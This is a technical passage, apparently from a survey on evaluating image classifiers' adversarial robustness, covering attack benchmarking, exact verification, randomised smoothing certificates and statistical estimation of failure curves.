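Each attack may use up to 2,000 queries per picture, which typically allows 1,000 iterations. Almost all attacks keep their default settings, but Carlini and Wagner's attack is an exception because its usual search over the constant c would far exceed the limit. Fixed-budget attacks search for the smallest successful perturbation budget in ten rounds, first by doubling or halving it and then by bisection, with about 100 iterations per round.

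Cinà and colleagues enforce the limit without changing any attack's code by wrapping the classifier in a program that counts passes. After the 2,000th pass, the wrapper returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack can finish normally but makes no further progress. The wrapper also stores the shortest successful perturbation it receives, because many implementations return the last one even when an earlier one was shorter, a fault that Cinà and colleagues say *Indicators of Attack Failure* exposed. Storing the shortest one makes the comparison fairer, but anyone who runs the same code without the wrapper may get worse results than the benchmark suggests.

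### The area and the optimality score

AttackBench summarises each attack by the area under its robust accuracy curve:

A = ∫ (1 − F(ε)) dε, from ε = 0 to ε₀

F is the failure curve that the attack produces. A smaller area means a stronger attack. The area also equals the average distance over all pictures if we count pictures misclassified before the attack as zero, and count failed attacks and distances above ε₀ as ε₀.

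For the reference, Cinà and colleagues take the shortest perturbation that any attack found for each picture. They set ε₀ to the largest of these distances, where the reference curve reaches zero robust accuracy. With c for the clean accuracy,

optimality = (c·ε₀ − A_attack) / (c·ε₀ − A_reference)

An attack that never succeeds has area c·ε₀, so it scores 0. An attack that matches the reference on every picture scores 1. An attack's global score, which determines its ranking, is its average score over the networks.

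Suppose there are two attacks and five pictures, one of which the classifier gets wrong from the start, so that c is 0.8.

| | Attack A | Attack B | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Picture 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Picture 3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Picture 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Picture 5 | 1.0 | fails | 1.0 |
| Area up to ε₀ = 1.0 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Optimality | 94% | 89% | 100% |
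| Median distance | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Attack A has the better score, but its median is 25% too high, while B's median matches the reference. An attack can therefore score well and still give an inaccurate ε_q, so anyone who needs the median should compare medians too. Failing on picture 5 doesn't lower B's score, because the reference distance there is already ε₀.

The most robust picture strongly affects the score. If picture 5 needed a perturbation of 3.0 instead of 1.0, and A still found it while B still failed, the scores would rise to 99% and 97% even with no change on the other four pictures. A score of 97% therefore does not mean that an attack comes within 3% of the minimum.

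### The leading attacks

The table lists the three best attacks in each norm with their global optimality. PDPGD is Matyasko and Chau's primal-dual attack with a proximal step, BIM is the iterated gradient-sign attack, and VFGA is a fast ℓ0 attack.

| Norm | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero 98.4%, FMN 85.3%, VFGA 80.2% | σ-zero 99.8%, FMN 87.5%, VFGA 71.2% |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD 93.2%, APGD 90.9%, FMN 90.4% | APGD 98.0%, PDPGD 97.3%, targeted APGD 94.8% |
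| ℓ2 | DDN 92.9%, APGD 92.9%, targeted APGD 92.2% | DDN 98.6%, targeted APGD 98.1%, BIM 97.3% |
| ℓ∞ | targeted APGD 97.6%, APGD 97.5%, BIM 94.6% | targeted APGD 99.2%, PDPGD 98.2%, FMN 98.2% |

APGD does surprisingly well for a fixed-budget attack that splits its queries among ten rounds. In ℓ∞, these results favour running bisection around APGD first, rather than FMN. Speed can still decide between attacks with similar results. In ℓ1 on ImageNet, APGD took about three times as long as PDPGD for a gain of 0.7 points.

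The ImageNet scores are mostly higher. The reference there comes from a smaller pool of attacks, which makes it easier for each attack to match and may explain part of the difference.

σ-zero, FMN and DDN share authors with AttackBench, which is worth knowing when they come out on top. The common limits and public code reduce the concern, and in ℓ1 and ℓ∞ the leading attacks come from other groups.

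Nearly all the top attacks normalise or project the gradient, so that its size doesn't determine the step length. The highest-scoring attacks also reduce their step size during the run. Cinà and colleagues identified these features by comparing the attacks' designs, not by testing attacks with and without each feature, so the evidence that they cause the high scores is only suggestive.

DDN and APGD tie in ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, but their scores differ by network. In the 2024 tables, APGD leads DDN by 92.8% to 83.2% on the masked network, while DDN leads by 88.7% to 81.1% on the network with a certified defence. Running both and keeping the shorter perturbation for each image compensates for the weaknesses of each. No attack reaches a global score of 100%, so in every norm the full pool of attacks found shorter perturbations than the best single attack.

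### The same attack in different libraries

Choosing a good attack is not enough, because implementations of the same attack can differ enormously.

| Attack and setting | Better implementation | Worse implementation |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, ℓ1, average over CIFAR-10 networks | original, 90.9% | ART, 25.6% |
| APGD, ℓ∞, average over ImageNet networks | AdvLib, 97.0% | original, 39.1% |
| FMN, ℓ2, undefended CIFAR-10 network | original, 97.6% | Foolbox, 66.2% |
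| Carlini–Wagner, ℓ2, undefended CIFAR-10 network | AdvLib, 96.0% | TorchAttacks, 65.3% |
| BIM, ℓ2, undefended CIFAR-10 network | Foolbox, 97.4% | ART, 34.2% |

Cinà and colleagues traced the first gap to a default setting. ART restarts APGD five times at each budget and the original doesn't, so ART's version uses up its queries before it has tried smaller budgets. The restarts are a fault only when queries are limited. For the ImageNet gap, they note that the original code uses cross-entropy loss and AdvLib uses a ratio of logit differences, but they report no test that isolates the effect of the loss. Some versions of FAB and of Carlini and Wagner's attack compute the gradients of two logits separately, which takes two backward passes when one would be enough and leaves fewer iterations within the query limit.

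The paper counts five programming errors but describes only three:

- The original Brendel–Bethge code crashes if any picture in the batch still has the right label after initialisation.
- DeepFool in TorchAttacks stops with an indexing error when a label in the batch equals the number of classes.
- Foolbox's ℓ0 version of FMN can run past the end of an array during its projection step.

All three stop the program, so users will notice them. Silent faults do more damage to a measurement. For example, Foolbox's ℓ2 version of FMN succeeded on 100% of the images and gave no sign that its perturbations were much longer than those from the original code.

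AttackBench also has faults. Its 2024 tables list 66.2% optimality in ℓ2 for TorchAttacks' version of APGD on the undefended network, although the attack made one forward pass and no backward passes. It succeeded on only 5.2% of the pictures, so by the definition its score should be about zero. Scores for attacks with very low success rates are best ignored.

### When every attack misses the same perturbation

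AttackBench's reference is the smallest perturbation found by any attack in the pool, and the true minimum may be smaller. Suppose that in the five-picture example the true margins of pictures 2, 3 and 4 were half the reference distances. Attack A would still score 94%, because the score uses only perturbations that some attack has found. Its score against the true margins would be 71%.

A pool of 102 implementations makes such a miss less likely, but much less so than 102 independent searches would, because many are copies of the same algorithm, all follow gradients, and all stop at 2,000 queries. Cinà and colleagues mention gradient-free attacks as a future extension. Until the pool includes them, the reference will be least trustworthy on the masked network, where an independent check is especially needed.

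An attack's score can also fall later, even if the attack doesn't change, because a new attack that finds smaller perturbations lowers the reference. When several attacks find perturbations of similar size, it is less plausible that they all missed a much smaller one, but only exact solutions or proofs can rule that out, and these are mostly limited to small networks.

### An order for the checks

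It makes sense to start with the checks that need very little compute. Most checks need only a few hundred images, and any fix means repeating them from the beginning. There is no standard threshold for "clearly shorter", but a drop of more than about 5% in the median perturbation length is a workable threshold for investigating further.

| Step | Check | Sign of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Classify every returned picture again and recompute its distance | A picture has the right label, a pixel is out of range, or an earlier perturbation in the run was shorter |
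| 2 | Count forward and backward passes | There are no backward passes, or the attack used up its queries before testing small budgets |
| 3 | Remove the limit on size | The failure rate levels off below 100% |
| 4 | Compare with a single gradient step of adjustable length | The single step finds shorter perturbations |
| 5 | Double the iterations, with a fresh schedule | The median distance keeps falling |
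| 6 | Restart from other points, with full-length runs | The best of several runs is clearly shorter than one run |
| 7 | Run the same attack from another library | The two medians differ clearly at equal settings |
| 8 | Run a gradient attack from another family | It is clearly shorter on many pictures, as APGD was against FAB on the masked network |
| 9 | Run a gradient-free search on a small sample | It beats the gradient attacks on more than a few pictures, which suggests masking |

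## Exact distances and guaranteed lower bounds

Attacks can miss the smallest perturbation that changes a label, so a guaranteed lower bound requires a proof that no perturbation below a given size changes it. Verifiers are programs that search for such proofs. Given enough time, a complete verifier either proves that no perturbation of size ε or less changes the label, or returns one that does. An incomplete verifier is faster but leaves some images undecided.

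A tiny network with two pixel values will serve as an example. If a and b are the changes to those values, its logit margin is

m = 2.5 − max(a + b, 0) − max(a − b, 0)

Each max is one rectified linear unit (ReLU). If a and b both stay within ±ε, the two units' outputs add up to at most 2ε. So the label can't change until ε exceeds 1.25, which is the ℓ∞ margin (ignoring the pixel range).

### Writing a network as a mixed-integer program

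Suppose a unit receives z and outputs y = max(z, 0), and that z stays between a negative number l and a positive number u for all perturbations in question. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, describe the unit with a switch s, which is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off:

- y ≥ z
- y ≥ 0
- y ≤ z − l(1 − s)
- y ≤ u·s
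- s ∈ {0, 1}

When s = 1, the third line becomes y ≤ z, which together with the first line gives y = z. When s = 0, the fourth line becomes y ≤ 0, which together with the second line gives y = 0. For the first unit of the example, with ε = 1, l is −2 and u is 2.

The layers between the units are weighted sums, so they are already linear. For each rival class, we add a linear constraint that the rival's logit must be at least as large as the true class's. To get the ℓ∞ margin, we add a variable t, require every pixel change to lie between −t and t, and minimise t. Some variables must be whole numbers, but standard solvers handle such problems and discard many combinations of switches without trying each one.

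A unit needs no switch if its bounds show that it is always on or always off. Tjeng and colleagues compute rough bounds first, then spend more time only on the units that these bounds leave open. Solving is much faster when few units remain open. One MNIST network with 4,804 units, trained for provable robustness, had on average 121 open units per picture at ε = 0.1, and the solver needed 3.5 seconds. A network of the same design with adversarial training had 546 open units and took 136 seconds.

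### Bisection with a verifier

Many verifiers only check whether an adversarial example exists within a fixed distance ε. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) use such a verifier to find the smallest adversarial distance by bisection, starting with the interval between 0 and the distance found by an attack. A proof that no adversarial example exists within the midpoint distance raises the lower end, while a counterexample reduces the upper end. They stop when the two ends are less than 0.001 apart.

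The earlier picture has a margin of 5.3/255. If an attack returns 6/255, the verifier finds proofs at 3/255, 4.5/255 and 5.25/255 and a counterexample at 5.625/255. After these four runs, the margin must lie between 5.25/255 and 5.625/255. Both ends are certain, unlike in bisection around an attack. If the verifier runs out of time, the interval stays wide but is still correct.

Timeouts are common, as the hardness proof by Katz and colleagues suggests. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) extends that proof to the problem of deciding whether any ℓ∞ perturbation within ε changes a ReLU network's label.

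### How far attacks were from the exact answer

Carlini and colleagues used an MNIST network with about 20,000 weights and fewer than 100 hidden units. They targeted all nine wrong labels for each of ten digits, for a total of 90 searches per setting. In ℓ∞, the exact search improved on Carlini and Wagner's attack by an average of 11.6% on both the ordinary network and an adversarially trained copy. In many individual cases the improvement was 30% or 40%.

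Those large gaps arose because gradient descent moved away from the nearest error and converged to a more distant one. Taking a small step towards the exact solution before the descent corrected the search, but taking random steps did not help much. This is a problem for checking an attack with random restarts, since it suggests that the restarts can find similar distances that are all too long.

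The verifier finished only 38 of the 90 searches on the ordinary network. The attack's mean distance was 0.042 on those 38 and 0.063 on all 90, so the exact comparison mostly covers the shorter distances. On the 35 searches that finished for both networks, the mean exact distance rose from 0.039 to 0.165 with adversarial training, and masked gradients can't explain that gain, at least in these cases.

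Tjeng and colleagues compared failure rates at a fixed ε. The table shows four MNIST networks that share a 4,804-unit design, with PGD as the attack.

| ε | Clean error | Failures PGD found | Exact failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% |

Each row describes a different network, so the rows don't form a failure curve. In the last row, PGD missed 43% of the pictures that fail only when perturbed, compared with 11% in the first. It was most likely to miss a picture whose margin was close to ε. APGD, which did not exist in 2017, would presumably do better.

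Marro and Lombardi compared the distances found by attacks with exact distances, using about 2,250 pictures each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and networks of roughly 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. For each picture, they kept the shortest ℓ∞ perturbation from a pool of six attacks and random noise, and computed the exact distance with Tjeng and colleagues' solver. On average, the pool's distances were 4.1% too long on MNIST and 2.2% too long on CIFAR-10. A faster version of the pool had average errors of 4.7% and 2.0%, and took roughly 8 hours on one desktop computer. The whole experiment, including the exact solutions, took about 45,000 core-hours.

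A linear fit predicting the exact distance from the pool's distance had an average R² above 0.99, so a simple correction would remove most of the error on these networks.

This is the best evidence that a good pool of attacks gets close to the margin, but it comes from easy conditions. The CIFAR-10 networks were only 32% to 56% accurate, and none of the networks had a defence designed to mask gradients. Marro and Lombardi also excluded the images for which the solver didn't reach the optimum (12% on MNIST and 16% on CIFAR-10), and those may well be hard for attacks too. An error of a few percent is only a reasonable guess for a larger network without gradient masking.

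### Bound propagation with branch and bound

Faster verifiers compute a lower bound on the logit margin over all perturbations within ε, rather than the exact minimum. If the bound is positive, no perturbation within ε can change the label.

The crudest bound comes from propagating intervals through the network. In the two-unit example, each unit lies between 0 and 2ε, so m is at least 2.5 − 4ε, which is positive for ε below 0.625. The true distance is twice that, 1.25. The bound is loose because it allows both units to reach 2ε at once, which no choice of a and b can achieve.

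Linear bounds keep track of how the units depend on a and b. If the switch s may take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints on one unit combine to

y ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

which is the straight line joining the ends of the ReLU's graph. In the example, the first unit is then at most (a + b + 2ε)/2 and the second at most (a − b + 2ε)/2. In the sum b cancels, leaving a + 2ε, or at most 3ε, so the certified radius rises to 0.83.

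Branch and bound closes the remaining gap by splitting the problem wherever a unit's state is open. At ε = 1.2 the linear bound on m is −1.1, which proves nothing. Splitting gives three cases:

- Both units on: their sum is 2a, at most 2.4.
- First on, second off: the sum is a + b, at most 2.4.
- First off: the linear bound on the second unit is at most 2.4.

In every case m is at least 0.1, so 1.2 is certified. The same argument works up to 1.25. In a real network the number of cases can double with every split, and most of the skill is in choosing which units to split and bounding many cases at once on a graphics processor. As *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) explains, the loose interval bounds are still popular for training because they are easier to optimise, while verifiers use the tighter ones after training.

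Branching matters a lot in practice. Tjeng and colleagues found that, on small MNIST networks, the best ℓ∞ lower bound from the incomplete verifiers they compared was less than half the exact distance.

### Lipschitz bounds

A limit on how fast the logit margin m can change is enough to give another lower bound. If a perturbation of size r never changes m by more than L·r, where L is a Lipschitz constant of m, then the picture's margin is at least m/L, with m taken at the original picture. For the linear classifier with w = (3, 4) and a score of 10, L is 5 in ℓ2 and the bound is 2, which equals the picture's exact margin.

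A small valid L is hard to find. In the two-unit network, the smallest valid L in ℓ∞ is 2, which gives the true margin of 1.25. The usual shortcut is to multiply together a limit for each layer, here 2 for the units' inputs and 2 for their sum. That gives L = 4 and a radius of 0.625, no better than the one from intervals. With many layers, the product can become so large that the radius is too small to be useful.

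Some researchers therefore design the network so that no logit can change by more than the ℓ2 size of the perturbation. The difference between two logits then changes by at most twice that size, so half the logit margin is a certified radius. Computing it takes a single forward pass, but the method can't measure existing classifiers that weren't designed this way.

### What verifiers could handle in 2025 and 2026

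Verification researchers hold a yearly competition in which the organisers run every tool on hardware of equal cost. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report eight teams and 25 benchmarks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, rank 13 tools and place α,β-CROWN first. α,β-CROWN combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound.

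The largest network among the 2026 benchmarks is VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters. Some of its tasks change just one pixel, and its inclusion doesn't mean that anyone solved the tasks. The benchmarks also include residual networks for CIFAR-100 with up to 19 convolutional layers, and vision transformers with two or three layers and about 60% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. The proposers test these transformers with a perturbation budget of 1/255, an eighth of the customary one.

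A better guide to routine use comes from running α,β-CROWN on six networks, with 10,000 test pictures per network and up to 1,000 seconds per picture. All six come from certified training, which optimises a network so that proofs succeed. CNN-7 is a seven-layer convolutional network, and TinyImageNet has pictures of 64 by 64 pixels in 200 classes. The last column adds the undecided pictures to the certified ones.

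| Data set and ε | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified | Undecided | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.0–72.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.3–74.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.5–36.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.6–35.9% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.8–30.2% |
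| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.4–32.4% |

Certified accuracy depends on how easy a network is to verify as well as on how robust it is. At 2/255, the wide network has clearly lower certified accuracy than the narrow one, but enough of its pictures are undecided that it could still be the more robust of the two.

Verifiers also have bugs. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one, and some benchmarks include problems whose answers the organisers know in advance. Rounding is another source of error, because a proof usually assumes exact arithmetic while the network runs in finite precision. Ladner and colleagues concede that whether a point very close to the boundary counts as a counterexample can depend on the details of the computation.

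### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works with ordinary large networks, including those for ImageNet. It gets around the difficulty by certifying a different classifier. Given a base network f, the smoothed classifier g returns the label that f gives most often under Gaussian noise:

g(x) = the class c with the largest P(f(x + η) = c), where η ~ N(0, σ²I)

Let p be the probability of that class. If p is above ½, no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

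R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

changes the label that g returns. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.58. The reason is that moving the picture a little moves the whole cloud of noisy copies a little, so p can fall only so fast, and it falls fastest when the boundary is flat, in which case R is the exact distance.

The formula gives a conservative radius when there are many classes, because it assumes that one rival class has all the remaining probability. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) discusses the tighter version, (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)), where p₂ is the runner-up's probability. This version can give a positive radius even when p is below ½. For p = 0.45, p₂ = 0.10 and σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.14.

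Nobody can compute p exactly for a deep network, so one runs f on many noisy copies of the input and uses a lower confidence bound on p. The usual setting is 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence. If 99,000 of the copies get the expected label, the bound is about 0.989, and using it instead of the observed 0.99 lowers the radius from 0.58 to 0.57.

Sampling also limits the radius. If all N copies get the same label, the lower bound on p at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/N). For N = 100,000 this is 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.8, so no picture can get a radius above about 3.8σ, however robust it is. The limit grows very slowly with N, and reaching 5σ would take about 24 million copies. The confidence level applies to each picture separately, so up to about ten of 10,000 certificates may be wrong.

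The certificate covers only g. The network f can classify 99% of the noisy copies correctly and still have an adversarial example at a distance of 0.01, because random noise almost never hits that example. So 0.58 is not a lower bound on f's margin, and it can't be paired with the distance of an attack on f. To bound g's margin from above as well, the attack has to target g, and computing each of g's labels takes many passes through f.

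Smoothing is little use for an existing network unless that network tolerates noise. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) shows that certified accuracy falls sharply when the base network wasn't trained on noisy pictures. Smoothing also takes a lot of computation. *RRISE* (2026) reports that certifying 50,000 ImageNet pictures with 100,000 samples each takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours.

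The choice of noise level σ involves a trade-off. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) reports these certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 for base networks trained only with added Gaussian noise. The ceilings follow from the 3.8σ limit.

| σ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 81.3% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% | 0.95 |
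| 0.5 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% | 1.9 |
| 1.0 | 51.5% | 36.5% | 23.8% | 13.1% | 3.8 |

The zeros in the first row come from the ceiling and don't show that the smoothed classifier fails at 1.0. More noise raises the ceiling but obscures the images. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) shows that when a class occupies a bounded region, the radius shrinks to zero past a certain σ, and the largest achievable radius falls as the number of dimensions grows.

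### The dispute over average certified radius

Papers on smoothing often reduce such a table to one number, the average certified radius, in which misclassified images count as zero. Sun and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using this average.

Their first objection is that a useless classifier can score well. On a balanced set with two classes and σ = 1, a classifier that always gives the same answer is right on half the pictures with p = 1. A second classifier might be right on every picture with p = 0.9. With 100 samples per picture, the second scores slightly higher, 0.756 against 0.750. With 200 samples, the constant classifier scores higher, 0.913 against 0.909, and it stays ahead as the number of samples increases because its radii keep growing.

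The other objection is that the average radius rewards work on easy pictures. With 100,000 samples, raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 lengthens the radius from 2.3σ to 3.0σ, which adds as much to the average as raising p on another picture from 0 to 0.76. Sun and colleagues deliberately exploited this by removing hard pictures from the training set and concentrating on the easy ones. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, their average rose from 0.562 to 0.760, slightly above the 0.757 of the best earlier method, CAT-RS, but accuracy at radius 0 fell from 68.7% to 59.3%.

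Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius, or the distribution of p when the number of samples varies. Their case against the average certified radius seems sound, and average margins have much the same weakness. But, as they accept, it doesn't show that the criticised training methods are worthless. At radius 0.5 and σ = 0.5, CAT-RS certifies 50.5% of the images and plain noise training 45.7%, so only CAT-RS guarantees a median margin of at least 0.5.

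No one seems to have published a defence of the average, but researchers still use it. For example, *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) analyses it alongside certified accuracy.

### The gap between the two curves

Attacks give an upper bound on a network's true robust accuracy at a given ε, and certificates give a lower bound. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) points out that, if both methods work correctly, robust accuracy under AutoAttack can never be lower than certified accuracy for the same network and ε.

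The gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy can be tiny or nearly 100 percentage points. *CTBENCH* (2024) reports both for MNIST networks at ε = 0.1. A network from certified training had 98.58% accuracy under attack and 98.52% certified accuracy, while one from adversarial training had 98.95% and almost 0%. The second network is probably about as robust as the first, since attacks on small networks come close to finding the smallest perturbation, but its certified accuracy doesn't show this.

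The narrow CNN-7 at 2/255 on CIFAR-10 falls in between. Its clean error is 16.46%. At 2/255 the verifier certified 66.04% of the images and left 6.58% undecided, so the remaining 27.38% fail. Because a failure curve never falls as ε grows, a measurement at one budget also bounds the curve at other budgets.

| ε | Failure rate, at least | Failure rate, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.46% | 16.46% |
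| Between 0 and 2/255 | 16.46% | 33.96% |
| 2/255 | 27.38% | 33.96% |
| Above 2/255 | 27.38% | 100% |

The perturbation size that gives a 25% failure rate is at most 2/255, and the median margin is more than 2/255. The size for a 30% failure rate could be above or below 2/255, and finding out which would require resolving the 658 undecided pictures.

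## Drawing the failure curve and comparing classifiers by it

Attacks and verifiers deal with one picture at a time. Turning the distances that the attacks found into a failure curve takes a few steps:

1. Give a distance of 0 to every picture that the classifier gets wrong before any perturbation.
2. For each other picture, keep the smallest distance that any attack found.
3. Sort the N distances from smallest to largest.
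4. Plot a staircase that rises by 1/N at each distance.
5. To find ε_q, multiply q by N, round up to a whole number k, and take the kth distance in the list.

With 1,000 pictures, the median margin is the 500th smallest distance and ε_5% is the 50th smallest. If the classifier also has certified radii, applying the same steps to them gives the upper bound on the curve.

The minimum over attacks should be computed for each picture before any summary, such as the median. Suppose attack A finds distances of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6 on three pictures, and attack B finds 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 on the same three. Both medians are 0.5, but the smallest distances for each picture are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1, so the best estimate of the median margin is 0.1.

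### Pictures on which every attack failed

Sometimes no attack fools the classifier on a picture, even at the largest size tried, say 5.0. The entry for that picture is then "above 5.0". Dropping the picture would make the classifier look weaker than it is, and entering 5.0 would invent a failure. The picture should stay in the count and go to the end of the sorted list. If 60 of 1,000 pictures end up there, the curve stops at 94%, and ε_q is available for any q up to that. (The entry is a statement about the attacks. It doesn't prove that the margin exceeds 5.0.)

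Medical statisticians have the same problem with patients who leave a study early or are still alive when it ends. They call such data right-censored, and *Computational Pathology* (2016) explains that they often use the Kaplan–Meier estimator to draw a survival curve from them. Whenever a patient dies, the estimator multiplies the surviving share by the fraction of patients still under observation who live past that time.

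Suppose an attack fools a classifier on three of five pictures, at distances 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. The searches on the other two pictures stopped without success at 0.3 and 0.5. The surviving share is 4/5 after 0.1 and 4/5 × 3/4 = 3/5 after 0.2. Only two pictures are still being searched at 0.4, so the share falls to 3/5 × 1/2 = 3/10, and the estimated failure rate at that distance is 70%.

That estimate assumes that the pictures that drop out are no more robust than the ones that remain, which is doubtful for attacks because a search is more likely to run out of time on a robust picture. Giving the range is safer. At 0.4, the attack has fooled the classifier on three pictures and might have fooled it on a fourth, so the rate is between 60% and 80%. Searching every picture up to the same perturbation size avoids the problem, because the Kaplan–Meier curve is then the ordinary staircase up to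 that size.

### How many pictures a target needs

Another set of test pictures would give a slightly different curve. For a picture drawn at random, the chance that its distance is at most the true ε_q is q, so the number of such pictures in a sample follows a binomial distribution, whatever the shape of the curve. Ialongo (2018), in *Confidence interval for quantiles and percentiles*, uses this to find a 95% interval for ε_q. It runs between the distances at ranks

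Nq ± 1.96 · √(Nq(1 − q))

For the median of 1,000 pictures, this is 500 ± 31, or the 469th to the 531st distance. The table extends the upper end by one rank, to the 532nd distance, which raises the coverage from just under 95% to just over 95%.

| Pictures | Ranks for the median | Ranks for a 1% target |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 to 61 | no lower end, up to 4 |
| 1,000 | 469 to 532 | 4 to 17 |
| 10,000 | 4,902 to 5,099 | 81 to 121 |

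With 1,000 pictures, ε_1% could be anywhere between the perturbation sizes at which 0.4% and 1.7% of the measured pictures fail. The interval for the median is much narrower relative to its target of 50%. Matching that relative width for ε_1% would take about 99,000 pictures, and the CIFAR-10 test set has only 10,000.

Intervals of this kind are also less reliable for low targets. In Ialongo's simulations, with samples of 20 to 120 values, they performed well for the median but often fell short of 95% coverage at the 2.5th percentile. Intervals that assume a particular distribution did better when the assumption was right, but nobody has established a standard distribution for margins.

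Clean errors can also make the lower end of the interval zero. The ImageNet network with 52.92% clean accuracy would misclassify about 471 of 1,000 unperturbed pictures, and each of these has distance 0. The lower end of the interval for its median margin is the 469th smallest distance, so it is 0.

These intervals cover only the choice of pictures. A weak attack shifts the whole curve, and more pictures don't correct that.

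Testing two classifiers on the same pictures gives a more precise comparison than their separate confidence intervals suggest. Suppose that at some ε both fail on 480 of 1,000 pictures, A alone fails on another 30, and B alone on another 10. The failure rates are 51% and 49%. If the two results came from separate samples, the standard error of the difference would be 2.2 percentage points, so the gap could easily be chance. But the classifiers disagree on only 40 pictures, which reduces the standard error to about 0.6 points. To estimate the uncertainty in the difference between two median distances, one can resample the pictures, keeping each picture's two distances together, and recompute the difference each time.

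### How one budget can mislead

Risse and colleagues measured the ℓ∞ failure rates of five CIFAR-10 networks on the full test set. The networks have the same small architecture, with two convolutional layers, but were trained differently. Wong and Kolter's robust loss trains a network on a provable bound, and maximum-margin regularisation (MMR) pushes the decision boundary away from the training images.

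| Training | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60% | 99% | 100% |
| Adversarial training | 38% | 68% | 92% |
| Wong and Kolter's robust loss | 43% | 57% | 73% |
| MMR with adversarial training | 42% | 63% | 84% |
| MMR for several norms at once | 54% | 74% | 91% |

Among the four robust methods, adversarial training has the lowest failure rate at 1/255 and the highest at 8/255. It does better than the robust loss at 1/255 but worse at 4/255, so a test at only one size could favor either method. Both gaps are far larger than the sampling error with 10,000 pictures. Adversarial training's last place at 8/255 is less certain, because it depends on a difference of one percentage point between rounded figures. Risse and colleagues used only PGD with a library's standard settings, so missed perturbations may account for part of the differences.

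Two classifiers' failure curves can cross any number of times. Risse and colleagues prove that, for any two finite lists of budgets with no budget in common, there are data and a pair of classifiers for which one classifier is more robust at every budget on the first list and less robust at every budget on the second. In their construction, the data are points on a line, and classifier L switches its label at −10 and classifier R at +10. All class-0 points lie to the left of −10 and all class-1 points to the right of +10, so both classifiers are always right on unperturbed data. For perturbations smaller than 20, only class-0 points can fail under L and only class-1 points under R, so each curve can take any shape independently of the other. If the class-0 points are at distances 1, 4 and 5 from L's switch, and the class-1 points are at distances 2, 3 and 6 from R's, then R is more robust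 at budget 1, L at 3, and R again at 5. The proof does not show that repeated crossings are common in practice.

A curve can also reflect how a network was trained. For MMR with adversarial training on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), the slope of the ℓ∞ failure curve changes at about 0.1, the budget used in training. Risse and colleagues suggest that this could indicate overfitting to the budget. Training may have pushed the boundary just past 0.1 from each picture and no further, which would give a good score at 0.1 but little protection beyond it. The evidence is thin, because they don't report retraining the same network at another budget to see whether the bend moves with it. And if 0.1 really is the largest change an attacker can make, a network that is robust only up to 0.1 does what its designers wanted.

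### Curves in different norms

For a linear classifier, the curves in different norms are stretched copies of one another. With w = (3, 4), every ℓ∞ margin is 5/7 of the ℓ2 margin, so the ℓ∞ curve is the ℓ2 curve compressed by that factor. With w = (5, 0), the two margins are equal. When these two classifiers give the same score, their ℓ2 margins are equal, but the ℓ∞ margin is 40% larger under w = (5, 0). Risse and colleagues note that two curves can cross in one norm and not in another because the factor differs between classifiers.

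With curved boundaries, changing the norm can even change the shape of the failure curve. Göpfert and colleagues placed points at an ℓ2 distance of exactly 1 from a parabola. The ℓ2 failure curve jumps from 0 to 100% at 1, while the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ curves rise gradually because the distances in those norms vary from point to point.

Two classifiers can also rank differently under different norms when each norm is used at its customary budget. Risse and colleagues compared a network trained with MMR for several norms with one trained with MMR against ℓ2 perturbations of 0.1. The ℓ2-trained network was more robust to ℓ∞ perturbations of 2/255 but less robust to ℓ2 perturbations of 0.1, the budget used in its training.

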